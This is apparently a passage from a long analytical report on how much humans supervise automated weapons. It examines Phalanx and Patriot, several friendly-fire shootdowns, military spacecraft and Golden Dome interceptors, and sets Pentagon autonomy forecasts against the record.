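The crew can't spend all of this time deciding. The radar needs several measurements to establish the object's course, and the ship's own missiles or bullets need time to reach it. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Rapier, a short-range British system, took 6 seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. In that time, the faster attacking missile covers about 5 km. If four such missiles arrive together and one person considers them in turn, that person has at most 8 seconds for each.

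A gun has less time still, because it has to wait until the missile is close. If it opens fire at 2 km, the slower missile is less than 7 seconds from the ship and the faster one about 2.4 seconds. An operator might have time to press a button, but not to decide whether to fire.

Tanks have even less time to react. Some carry active protection systems, which shoot at incoming anti-tank missiles and rockets. A system that takes 0.3 seconds to react can stop a typical missile only if the enemy fired it from at least 400 metres away. All 17 models in Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey complete the whole sequence without human authorisation. The crew can switch the system off but can't supervise individual shots.

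### Why armed forces trust automatic fire here

Navies want automatic fire because it is fast, but it is useful only if it rarely hits the wrong thing. They trust it partly because an anti-ship missile is easy to recognise by its high speed, low altitude and course towards the ship, all of which radar can measure. If the gun identifies its target correctly, it destroys an object with nobody inside. The gun covers only a few kilometres around the ship, and its supervisors are aboard. The American directive exempts such local defences from senior review if they meet similar conditions.

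These conditions hold less well on land. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that automatic guns on ships may also fire at surface craft such as fast attack boats, while those on land do not fire at ground vehicles. They attribute this mainly to the greater risk on land of harming bystanders or hitting the wrong target. Phalanx also has a land version, which the U.S. Navy says defends against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs.

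### What Phalanx does by itself

Phalanx carries its own radars, so it can work without the ship's other sensors. One radar searches the surroundings. When it detects an object, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed lies within set limits. If the object passes all three checks, the gun tracks it and fires when it comes into range. Radar follows both the bullets and the target, and the computer corrects the aim, then assesses whether the target is destroyed. According to the U.S. Navy, no other close-in weapon in service performs all these functions by itself.

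None of the three checks establishes whose aircraft or missile it is. Many air defence systems send a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but guns of this type usually lack it. A friendly jet flying low and fast straight at the ship could therefore pass all three checks.

People have to prevent this beforehand. They can adjust the speed limits by hand, so that the gun ignores anything slower or faster. Operators of air defence systems generally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft, and use them to define zones where it is safe to fire. This protects the aircraft only while they keep to those paths and somebody keeps the information current.

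Phalanx has two main modes. In manual mode, the computer searches for, evaluates and tracks targets, then recommends firing, but an operator must fire the gun from a nearby panel or from the combat information centre, the ship's control room. In automatic mode, the gun carries out the whole sequence, including firing, without waiting for an operator. The operator can still override it and make it disengage, which prevents the next burst but doesn't stop bullets already fired.

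In both modes the operator sees the computer's conclusion more easily than the evidence for it, though an operator who knows that a helicopter is due back may still have a reason to refuse. The current version, Block 1B, gives the operator more evidence. *Last line of defense*, by the gun's maker, RTX, describes control stations at which operators can see and identify a target before firing. Block 1B can also attack small boats, helicopters and drones. A camera is especially useful for these targets, since a small boat's speed and course reveal little about whether its crew are attackers or fishermen. They are also slower than missiles, so the operator may have time to look.

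### How a Patriot crew learns what is coming

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that systems like it can run either with a human in the loop, who can also influence the engagement before the launch decision, or in an automatic mode with a human on the loop. Commanders choose the mode based on the kind of threat and how close it is.

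The operators see the approaching object only as a symbol on the radar screen. The computer selects the symbol by comparing the object's speed, height and angle of descent with stored criteria and taking account of any IFF reply. The symbol might stand for an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery.

IFF can only confirm that an object is friendly. An object that doesn't reply may be an enemy missile, but it may also be a friendly aircraft that has a broken transponder (the device that sends the reply) or that would have answered a different code.

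### The British Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Army Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, a symbol on the battery's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading directly for the battery. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they launched a missile that killed both men in the Tornado instantly.

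The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from the classification to the Tornado's destruction at three minutes. Both figures could be right, since the longer period includes the interceptor's flight.

The crew had followed their rules, but the RAF board found fault with much of what they had been given to work with. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on missiles from all over the world, which made them so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected what Iraq was known to have. The crew had been trained "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", with little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

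The battery also had limited information. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, which here means working without the missing connection, not firing automatically. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries but lacked the codes for the unencrypted kind that all coalition aircraft also used.

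The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder almost certainly had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Some failures of this sort set off no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for aircraft with broken IFF, but the crew had no way of knowing they needed it. Planners had also written the return route without considering where the Patriot batteries were and which way they might fire.

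The American inquiry reached a narrower conclusion. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British explanation is more convincing. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, but narrower criteria or a short delay probably would have too, and the army running the battery could have arranged both.

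A human was in the loop for this launch and had a minute, far longer than a Phalanx operator gets. The crew spent it on the checks they had learned. Automation bias may have played a part, but the army had also taught them to trust the machine.

### The American F/A-18

On 2 April, eleven days after the British crew died, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The American investigation found that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

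If all three relied on the same kind of radar data and the same software, their agreement added little, as would a second approval at Minab based on the same database entry. An air controller who knew that White was flying back to his carrier would have been a better check.

Much less is public about this case than about the Tornado. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, but that Central Command's published summary gave no details and didn't explain the misidentification. These findings don't establish what the crews did in the last seconds, or whether a person or the automatic mode gave the final command.

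Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion, but also shot down two coalition aircraft and targeted a third. Nobody fired at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were likely to land. The system did well against ballistic missiles, which are easier to recognize than aircraft because they follow a steep, predictable path. Its mistakes involved aircraft, at a time when the coalition was flying most of the aircraft that a radar could find.

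### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had Aegis, the system that connects an American warship's radars, computers and missiles, but people made the decision to fire. Aegis also has a fully automatic mode, which according to Boulanin and Verbruggen crews reserve for defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

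The computer's data were largely correct. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite reports that Aegis detected the airliner accurately and showed the crew that it was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The officers were under stress and already believed that a combat aircraft was coming to attack them. They thought it was descending and fired in what they took to be self-defence.

The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification, while the crew of the Vincennes overlooked correct data. Teaching crews to trust the computer more might have saved the airliner, but the same training helped to destroy the Tornado. Teaching them to trust it less would make them more likely to overlook correct data. Crews need a way to tell whether the computer is wrong, and in both cases watching the object's flight path might have provided one, since an object that keeps climbing is probably not diving to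 attack and one that levels off to land is probably not a missile.

Boulanin and Verbruggen conclude that human supervision can itself cause trouble if operators lack training or the display is too complicated to use in an emergency. On the Vincennes, an automatic mode with badly chosen criteria might also have shot down the airliner, so it doesn't follow that the ship should have fired automatically.

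### The Gettysburg's own jets

A more recent case shows that an order to stop can come too late even when many people could give it. Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg was protecting the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at American ships. The Gettysburg launched two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The first destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected safely. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

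The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) does not specify which mode Aegis was in. But investigators quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* blame the captain's "decision to shoot", so a human seems to have been in the loop.

*Five minutes of chaos*, Seck's Military Times article about the investigation, reports that the crew had tagged both jets as "unknown" and believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship's IFF and Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing for weeks, but the people on watch thought both were working. As with the Tornado, they took silence from a friendly aircraft as a sign that it wasn't friendly. The Gettysburg had also reduced its radar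 coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having equipment trouble.

Yet the investigators found that people across the strike group had enough information and enough time to prevent the mistake, according to a passage quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Others on watch failed in their duty of "forceful backup", which is to challenge a wrong decision. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, so its crew had little practice working with the people who should have challenged them.

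The two launches came within about a minute of each other. In that time, somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Seck, the officer running the strike group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The investigators also thought that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

### Whether a veto of a few seconds counts

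Critics of supervised automatic fire argue that a veto is nominal if nobody can use it sensibly. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* therefore treats the human as out of the loop in Phalanx. To stop a mistaken attack, an operator has to notice the target, suspect an error, find some evidence and press the button. In the 2.4 seconds before a fast missile arrives, the operator has time only to press the button. Almost any operator would let the gun fire anyway, knowing that a wrong veto may sink the ship and that a wrong shot will look like self-defence.

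Extra time helps operators only if they learn more during it. The Patriot crew had a minute and the Gettysburg's watch had longer, but neither prevented the shot. On this view, the person at the console whom military spokespeople point to can be blamed for the result but has no power to change it.

Defenders reply that people control the weapon earlier, when they choose the mode, the area and the rules. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Schneider interviews Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive. Horowitz describes an operator switching Phalanx to automatic when too many missiles are coming in to handle by hand. He says a human is always responsible for the use of force, and he places that responsibility with a trained commander who decides to use the weapon when doing so is lawful. He adds that armed forces want reliable weapons because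 their own people's lives depend on them.

This reply is persuasive for a ship in open water with missiles approaching. The captain knows roughly what the gun will fire at and can see that nothing else nearby looks similar. Turning on the automatic mode is then a decision about a particular attack, a minute or two before the gun fires. If the captain leaves the mode on for a week, the decision also covers aircraft and boats that nobody had considered when the captain made it.

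The reply also relies on decisions made in advance, which can be just as wrong. In the Tornado's case, people had set the criteria, written the rules, trained the crew and planned the routes long before the launch, when no missile was approaching, and they still got several of these wrong. Control in advance works only if somebody revises the settings when friendly aircraft return or a radio stops working, and on the Gettysburg the people on watch didn't know that their equipment had failed.

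Under Horowitz's principle, a commander is also responsible for a shot that nobody could have stopped, as with a CAPTOR mine. This may be acceptable for a gun that shoots at missiles, because the alternative is often to lose the ship. That justification is weaker when the target might have people in it.

A late veto still has some value, because it could save a second aircraft even if it doesn't save the first. On the Gettysburg, a prompt order to cease fire might have prevented the launch at the other jet. An operator watching Phalanx can likewise stop it after one mistaken burst, which matters if a flight of friendly aircraft is approaching. The veto is best thought of as a way to limit the damage from a mistake, since preventing one depends mostly on the settings.

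### Sentry guns

Sentry guns use much the same technology against people, but usually don't need to react as fast. Someone walking at 5 km/h takes 12 minutes to cover a kilometre, which gives a soldier plenty of time to look at a camera picture and call out a warning. Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models of sentry gun, two South Korean and one Israeli. Samsung's SGR-A1, completed in 2006, was a candidate for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, but the 1953 armistice bars such weapons there. The South Korean army tried it in Afghanistan and Iraq, and had retired it by 2017. Press reports have described a mode in which it could fire by itself, while Samsung has maintained that a person had to give the order. The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Both claims could be true if the gun was able to fire alone but the version soldiers received was set to wait for a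 command.

### The five questions

The answers for Phalanx assume that it is in automatic mode.

| Question | Phalanx | Patriot when an operator must approve | Patriot in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| How narrowly does a human define the target? | Anything within the speed limits that is on course to hit the ship | One object, which the operator sees as a symbol | Any object that meets the programmed criteria |
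| When is the last human decision? | When somebody turns on automatic mode, unless the operator overrides it | At the launch command | When somebody selects the mode, unless the operator steps in |
| Can anyone stop the attack? | Yes, but often with only seconds to do so; nobody can recall the bullets | Yes, by refusing to launch; not publicly clear afterwards | Yes, if the operator spots a mistake before launch; not publicly clear afterwards |
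| For how long, and over what area, does it act alone? | Seconds for each target, within a few kilometres of the ship; the mode may stay on much longer | It tracks and classifies by itself but doesn't launch | Perhaps a minute or more for each target, within the range of its missiles; the mode may stay on longer |
| What makes it stop by itself? | A destroyed target, one that no longer passes the checks, or lack of ammunition | The lack of a launch command | An object that no longer meets the criteria, or empty launchers |

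## Space robots: the X-37B and inspection satellites

No state has acknowledged having an armed robot in orbit that chooses its own targets, though the United States has acknowledged having weapons there. *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (Albon, 2026) quotes a speech of 14 September 2026 in which Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced weapons "capable of defending the joint force against hostile adversary action". He would not say what kind they were, how many there were, when they were launched or whether they had been tested, according to *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons* (Stassis, 2026). A Space Force spokesperson added that the military's combatant commands could direct their use for attack or defence, according to *Mỹ lần đầu thừa nhận triển khai vũ khí trên quỹ đạo* (2026), from the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức.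 The spokesperson's statement gives commanders authority over the weapons' use but leaves open who or what selects each target.

China's Foreign Ministry was asked whether China had also deployed weapons in orbit. In the reply printed in the state newspaper Global Times' *US-claimed deployment of orbital weapons ‘exposes space hegemony’* (2026), the spokesperson said that China opposes weapons in space but did not say whether it has any there.

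More is publicly known about military spacecraft that can approach, inspect or move other spacecraft. These can do harm without carrying a weapon. A spacecraft that can tow a dead satellite can probably tow a working one too, and if it approaches too fast, it can hit the satellite and damage it.

### What controllers do and what software does

In routine flight, controllers on the ground plan the satellite's work and send it a timetable of commands. The onboard computer carries out the commands, keeps the solar panels facing the Sun and the antenna facing the Earth, and checks for faults. If it detects a serious fault, it normally stops its task, turns the panels to the Sun and waits for instructions. Many satellites do the same if they receive no commands for a set time, much as a Reaper flies a programmed route after losing its link.

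To approach another satellite, controllers first use tracking data from the ground to calculate a series of engine firings that bring the two orbits together, often over several days. They usually choose a path that will miss the target if the engine fails. Closer in, ground measurements are too coarse, so the spacecraft measures the distance with its own cameras, radar or lasers, and its software works out the corrections. A cautious operator adds hold points, where the spacecraft stops approaching until someone approves the next step. The software also needs rules for backing away, for instance if the target leaves the camera's view.

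Human controllers do the least during docking. In the last few metres, the spacecraft has to make many small corrections, and a badly controlled contact can push the target away. Controllers approve the final approach and can order the spacecraft to back away while the link works, but software normally steers. A dead satellite is harder to catch because it may be tumbling and can't hold itself steady.

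In April 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft attempted to approach an old communications satellite without human supervision. Navigation errors made it use too much fuel, and it bumped into the satellite, though both spacecraft survived. DART could not receive commands, so the controllers could not have stopped it.

### Delay and gaps in contact

A satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,786 km above the equator, circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot and one ground station always has a line of sight to it. A signal takes about 0.24 seconds to get there and back. In that time, a spacecraft approaching another at 10 cm a second moves 2.4 cm. Equipment usually adds more delay than distance does, which is largely why commands to a Reaper take 1.2 seconds by satellite.

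A satellite in low orbit, 500 km up, is close enough to reply almost instantly, but it circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and is in range of any one ground station for at most about 12 of them. For the remaining 83 minutes or more, operators relying on that station can neither monitor the satellite nor intervene. Because the Earth rotates beneath it, the satellite doesn't come within range of the station at all on some orbits.

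More ground stations shorten the gaps, and relay satellites in higher orbits can nearly close them. The X-37B's eighth mission was to test laser communications through commercial satellite networks (Albon, 2025, *Space Force to launch eighth X-37B spaceplane flight next month*). A narrow laser beam is also harder to jam than a radio signal. Without relays, the spacecraft's controllers can still plan around the gaps because they can predict them to the second, whereas an Orca's planners can't be as certain when the next message will come. The spacecraft's controllers can make it wait at a safe distance and start the last approach when it comes back into view.

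### The X-37B

The X-37B is an American robot spaceplane that looks like a small space shuttle. It is about 8.8 metres long, with a cargo bay roughly the size of a pickup truck's bed, according to the Czech article *Po 908 dnech ve vesmíru přistál sám* (Centrum.cz). A rocket launches it, and it glides back to a runway. Boeing built two, and by March 2025 they had completed seven missions between them, the longest lasting 908 days.

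NASASpaceflight's *X-37B launches USSF-36 mission aboard Falcon 9* (2025) reports that the X-37B became the first American spaceplane to land on a runway autonomously on 3 December 2010. The Soviet shuttle Buran had landed without a crew in 1988. People choose the runway and the time of return. Once the spaceplane has slowed enough to leave orbit, it can't go back up, and it lands without engine power, so its software has to guide it through the descent and touchdown in one attempt.

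This is difficult flying, but it involves no choice of target. The runway is in a known place, nobody is trying to deceive the sensors, and controllers can keep other aircraft away.

The public knows much less about how the spaceplane operates in orbit. Engadget's *The secretive X-37B space plane snapped this picture of Earth from orbit* reports that on its seventh mission it changed its orbit by repeatedly dipping into the upper atmosphere, which saves fuel. The Space Force has not said how much of this maneuver the software planned. The eighth mission, which began in August 2025, carried what the U.S. Space Force's *US Space Force scheduled to launch eighth X-37B mission* (2025) calls the best quantum inertial sensor yet tested in space. Such a sensor could help a spacecraft navigate without satellite signals, but would not help the spacecraft decide what to do.

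The secrecy has encouraged guesses about spying and weapons. HuffPost Greece's *X-37B* says there is no public evidence of a weapons test on the fifth flight, which lasted 780 days. Global Times nevertheless counts the X-37B among American space weapons. Nothing in the public record rules out that its cargo bay could carry a weapon, but any claim that it does is a guess.

China also has a secret spaceplane, the Shenlong. TRT World's *US military's secretive space plane blasts off from Florida* puts its third launch two weeks before the X-37B's seventh. According to the regional newspaper Báo Gia Lai's *Khi vệ tinh trở thành mục tiêu trong cạnh tranh quân sự* (2026), the Shenlong released a small satellite in June 2026 in a region with many commercial and military satellites. The release may worry the owners of those satellites, but it doesn't show what the small satellite is for or who controls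 it.

### American inspectors in geostationary orbit

The US military has operated inspection satellites near geostationary orbit since 2014 under the Geosynchronous Space Situational Awareness Program (GSSAP). They drift slightly above or below the belt of geostationary satellites and so pass them one after another. The military says openly that GSSAP satellites can manoeuvre close to objects of interest. In 2016 it sent one to look at MUOS-5, an American naval communications satellite that had stalled before reaching its intended orbit.

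Controllers have plenty of time to plan a pass. A satellite 50 km below the geostationary belt gains about 470 km a day on the satellites in it, a relative speed of 5.5 metres a second, which is slower than many people cycle. If it starts 1,000 km behind its target, controllers have about two days before the pass, and they can stay in contact with the satellite throughout.

In January 2022, commercial trackers saw one of these inspectors, USA 270, approach two Chinese satellites. Both moved away, and one took up a position from which it had a sunlit view of the American satellite. The trackers saw only the movements, so their observations don't show whether any of the satellites acted autonomously. Teams on the ground could easily have planned the movements in the time they had, but good software could also have produced them.

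### Shijian-21

China launched Shijian-21 in October 2021 and described it as a test of ways to reduce space debris. In January 2022 the spacecraft took hold of a dead Chinese navigation satellite, towed it about 3,000 km above the geostationary belt, released it and returned to the belt. An American tracking company's telescopes followed both spacecraft, so the tow is among the best-documented operations by any military or possibly military robot in orbit.

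China has not published how software and controllers divided the work of capturing the dead satellite. The short delay would have let people on the ground supervise each step and perhaps steer part of the approach, although software probably made the final corrections. Shijian-21 did not need to choose a target, because its operators surely picked the satellite before the approach began.

Shijian-21's purpose is also disputed. Moving a dead satellite to an empty orbit is useful, and China did what it said it would do. American officials have warned that a spacecraft able to grab a satellite could grab someone else's. It could, but a working satellite can move away, and an approach at a few metres a second gives its owners time to notice. In 2025 Shijian-21 apparently docked with another Chinese satellite, Shijian-25, probably to test refuelling, which would allow more journeys for either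 purpose.

### Cosmos 2542 and 2543

Russia launched Cosmos 2542 in November 2019, and in December that satellite released a smaller one, Cosmos 2543. In January 2020, observers noticed that Cosmos 2542 had adjusted its orbit to stay roughly 150 to 300 km from USA 245, an American spy satellite. On 15 July 2020, Cosmos 2543 released another object at high speed. US Space Command called this a test of an anti-satellite weapon. Russia said it was inspecting its own satellites and threatened nobody.

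Tracking data confirm the movements and the release. The object's speed supports the American interpretation, since an inspection satellite would have little need to move away so fast. But the object struck nothing, so its purpose can only be inferred.

Even if it was a weapon, the test isn't evidence of autonomy. Russian controllers could have planned the change of orbit days ahead and entered the time of release while the satellite was in view of a ground station. The satellite would then have been following a timetable while out of contact. Observers who track a manoeuvre made between ground stations can't tell from the satellite's path whether a person had ordered it.

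### A robot with arms

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has spent years developing a two-armed robot to service satellites in geostationary orbit. The Naval Research Laboratory built the arms and their control system, and Northrop Grumman's SpaceLogistics is responsible for the spacecraft that carries them. By late 2024 the laboratory had finished testing the arms in a chamber that simulates conditions in space, and the plan was to launch in 2026. The robot is meant to inspect satellites, free stuck parts and attach new equipment, with the owners' permission.

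DARPA's published plans combine automatic operation with control from the ground. A person can study a stuck solar panel for an hour and decide where to push. Software is better at reacting when the robotic arm touches the satellite, because the force may change before a picture reaches the ground.

The Pentagon's directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover a robot that only repairs satellites. Its application is less clear if the robot uses the same arms to bend an enemy's antenna, which would make it act as a weapon. The directive would presumably apply to a version that the Pentagon intended for this use. It would also cover a satellite that jams others, but its senior review exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. A jamming satellite that chose its own targets could therefore reach orbit without the special scrutiny that people often assume an autonomous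 space weapon would get.

### Golden Dome's interceptors

The United States also plans to put weapons in orbit that would be very difficult to supervise. These space-based interceptors are the most contentious part of Golden Dome, President Trump's proposed missile defence for the country. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) defines them as satellites that ram ballistic missiles while the missiles' engines are still burning. The Space Force's programme also covers interception in later stages of flight.

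A missile is easiest to see during this boost phase, but it lasts less than three minutes for modern solid-fuel missiles, according to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. A companion article, *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, estimates that the system could not confidently fire until at least 75 seconds after launch. For most current long-range missiles, the interceptor would then have 45 to 75 seconds to arrive. Some submarine-launched missiles can reach an American city after burning for about 100 seconds, which would leave the interceptor about 25 seconds.

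#### The price of a pause

Any time a person spends deciding leaves the interceptor less time to fly. If it flies at a steady speed, halving its flight time halves the distance it can cover, so it can protect only a quarter of the area. The defence then needs about four times as many interceptors in orbit to have one close enough. The same rough geometry can be used to estimate how many extra interceptors a 20-second decision would require.

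| Time available after the earliest shot | Time left after 20 seconds of thought | Interceptors needed, compared with firing at once |
|---|---|---|
| 75 seconds | 55 seconds | About 1.9 times as many |
| 45 seconds | 25 seconds | About 3.2 times as many |
| 25 seconds | 5 seconds | 25 times as many |

Real interceptors have to accelerate and descend, so the cost of giving a person twenty seconds to think would probably be higher, and could exceed that of most weapons programmes. The constellation may already need thousands of satellites, and Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă* cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate of more than $700 billion for it.

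A person might still approve a shot within a few seconds, but would have to accept the computer's description of what had taken off, as the Patriot crew accepted the symbol for the Tornado. A supervisor could instead let the system fire and try to stop a mistake, but this raises the same doubts about a late veto as Phalanx does. Human control fits best before any launch, when people choose which regions the system watches, what counts as an attack and when it may fire by itself.

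Those choices would have to allow for peaceful rockets. A rocket carrying astronauts also has a bright exhaust, and its path may not differ clearly from a missile's in the first minute. Operators could load announced launches into the system, but this wouldn't help if a launch was changed late or never announced. An interceptor could mistakenly destroy another country's rocket above that country's territory, and if the country has nuclear weapons, this might start the war the system is meant to prevent.

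#### What officials have said

Officials have not promised that a person will approve every shot. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in August 2026 that operators would be able to choose the amount of automation, "from none to fully automated" (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*). In September he said the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and more automated as the threat accelerates (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*). Major General Mark Piper of the North American air defence command wants to move beyond systems that wait for decisions at human speed (La Nación, *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*). A year earlier, an executive at Booz Allen Hamilton, which later became one of the contractors, spoke of moving people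 from "in the loop" to "on the loop" (Defense One, 2025).

Guetlein's arrangement resembles the modes on Phalanx and Patriot, but it is poorly suited to a surprise attack. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, the first stage of Golden Dome is meant to deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a strike intended to kill America's leaders without warning. Such a strike would come while the system was still in its peacetime setting, so either a person would have to approve the shots within seconds or that setting would have to allow automatic fire.

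The problem is less serious for the first stage than it sounds, because that stage relies largely on weapons the Pentagon already owns. Interceptors that hit warheads later in flight have more time, since the warheads coast through space for 30 to 45 minutes, and a person could be in the loop for much of that period. Boost-phase interceptors don't have this option.

Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome but ask who would decide that a threat had accelerated, and what would happen if an enemy learned how to trigger the change. They want people to write the rules in advance and rehearse them, as in Israel, where a radar detection can set off sirens with no human involved. The advice is sensible, but the comparison makes automatic fire look safer than it is, because a false interception destroys something and a false siren only sends people to a shelter for a few minutes. Israel has also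 rehearsed its rules against thousands of real launches, which nobody can do with nuclear missiles.

The directive would probably require the senior review for boost-phase interceptors that chose their own targets, because an interceptor over another continent is hardly the kind of local defence that the directive exempts.

None of these systems works yet. Twelve companies have contracts worth up to $3.2 billion for prototypes, and ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* reports that a final test against a missile in flight is due in 2029. Guetlein has said he will not proceed if the interceptors cost too much. In December 2026, Adevărul, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two other firms from the competition to write the software that would coordinate the armed satellites. That software will have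 to follow whatever rule officials adopt on human approval, but they have not published one.

### The five questions

Public evidence is not enough to answer any of the five questions about the weapons that Meink announced. For spacecraft with no known weapon, "attack" in the table means a hostile approach or capture.

| Question | X-37B | GSSAP and Shijian-21 | Cosmos 2542 and 2543 | Planned boost-phase interceptor |
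|---|---|---|---|---|
| How narrowly does a human define the target? | No known target | Probably one satellite | Probably one satellite or orbit; not settled | Not settled; possibly any missile that meets the criteria |
| When is the last human decision? | For landing, when controllers order the return; otherwise not settled | Not settled; controllers could approve each step | Not settled; possibly at the last contact before a manoeuvre | Seconds before firing, or when somebody selects the automatic setting |
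| Can anyone stop the attack? | No known attack; controllers can't reverse the descent | Probably, since contact can be continuous | Probably while in contact; not settled during gaps | Not settled; at most seconds before firing |
| For how long, and over what area, does it act alone? | During the descent to a runway; in orbit, not settled | Not settled; perhaps only the last metres of an approach | Not settled; a gap can last over 80 minutes with one station and no relay | Up to about 75 seconds of flight after firing; the automatic setting might last much longer |
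| What makes it stop by itself? | Landing; its rules in orbit are not public | Not public; probably a fault or an abort rule | Not public | Not settled; impact or a miss ends the flight |

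## How far supervision was expected to shrink, and how far it has

Since at least 2005, American military planners have expected people to supervise weapons less closely as sensors and computers improve. They were largely right about flying, but mostly wrong, or too early, about choosing and attacking targets. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 still makes the same prediction in similar words.

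### The forecasts

The Pentagon publishes a long-range plan for its uncrewed vehicles every few years. The 2005 edition, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005–2030*, ranked aircraft on a ten-step scale from remotely guided aircraft to fully autonomous swarms. The scale covered flying and cooperation but not permission to shoot, so an aircraft could rank high on it and still need a person's approval for every attack.

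The 2009 edition predicted that the decision to fire would "remain under the full control of a human operator" for a significant period, while software took over many other parts of the firing sequence. It said the decision might be fully automated once officials had settled the questions of law, safety and rules of engagement. The 2011 edition looked forward to "gradually reducing the degree of human control and decision making required" for uncrewed forces.

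The Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047* went further. It said, "Increasingly humans will no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'". It expected AI to let aircraft make combat decisions within legal and policy limits, "without necessarily requiring human input". By 2047, an aircraft might notice something and react to it in microseconds. The plan said political and military leaders would first have to resolve the legal and ethical questions of letting a machine make lethal decisions.

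Later forecasts were more cautious. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen judged that humans would still make the final decisions on targeting. The Pentagon's roadmap for 2017–2042 foresaw an armed robotic wingman, but a human would still decide whether to engage a target. It also stated that the Defense Department had no weapon able to search for, select and attack targets without an operator's input. This claim is hard to reconcile with the Phalanx gun's automatic mode, unless switching the gun on counts as input.

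| Forecast | Record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aircraft will fly themselves and cooperate in groups (2005) | Mostly true of flight; no fully autonomous swarm is publicly known to be in American service |
| A human will control the decision to fire for a long time (2009 roadmap) | True of the Reaper; the Air Force promises the same for its new uncrewed fighters |
| Humans will move from "in" to "on" the loop (Air Force, 2009) | True of how the new fighters fly; the Air Force says a person will still order each shot |
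| One person will direct several aircraft (Air Force, 2009) | In public tests, F-22 pilots have directed one at a time |
| Human control will gradually decline (2011) | True of steering and finding targets; much less clearly true of approving attacks |
| Humans will remain the arbiters of targeting (SIPRI, 2017) | Mostly true; Russia's V2U is the main reported exception |

Several of these plans run to 2030 or beyond, so the forecasts may still come true. But CAPTOR and the Harpy could attack without an operator decades ago, and engineers have since given the Tomahawk a data link, the Harop an operator and Phalanx a camera, which let people supervise an attack more closely than before. This history contradicts the assumption in the American forecasts that close supervision came first and would then decline.

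The forecasts were also mostly about who fires, and much less about the software that recommends targets. Humans approved the Minab strike, but they relied on a false record that their software did not flag. Measuring supervision only by who gives the order would not reveal this change.

### What reduces supervision

Speed is the oldest reason for taking people out of an attack, and it is a good one when a gun has only seconds to stop a missile. The April 2026 doctrine extends this argument to targeting in general. According to Bloomberg News, it says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told Congress in September that AI has already cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, according to Oliverio. She warned that the person who makes the final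 decision may have neither the time nor the information to challenge the machine.

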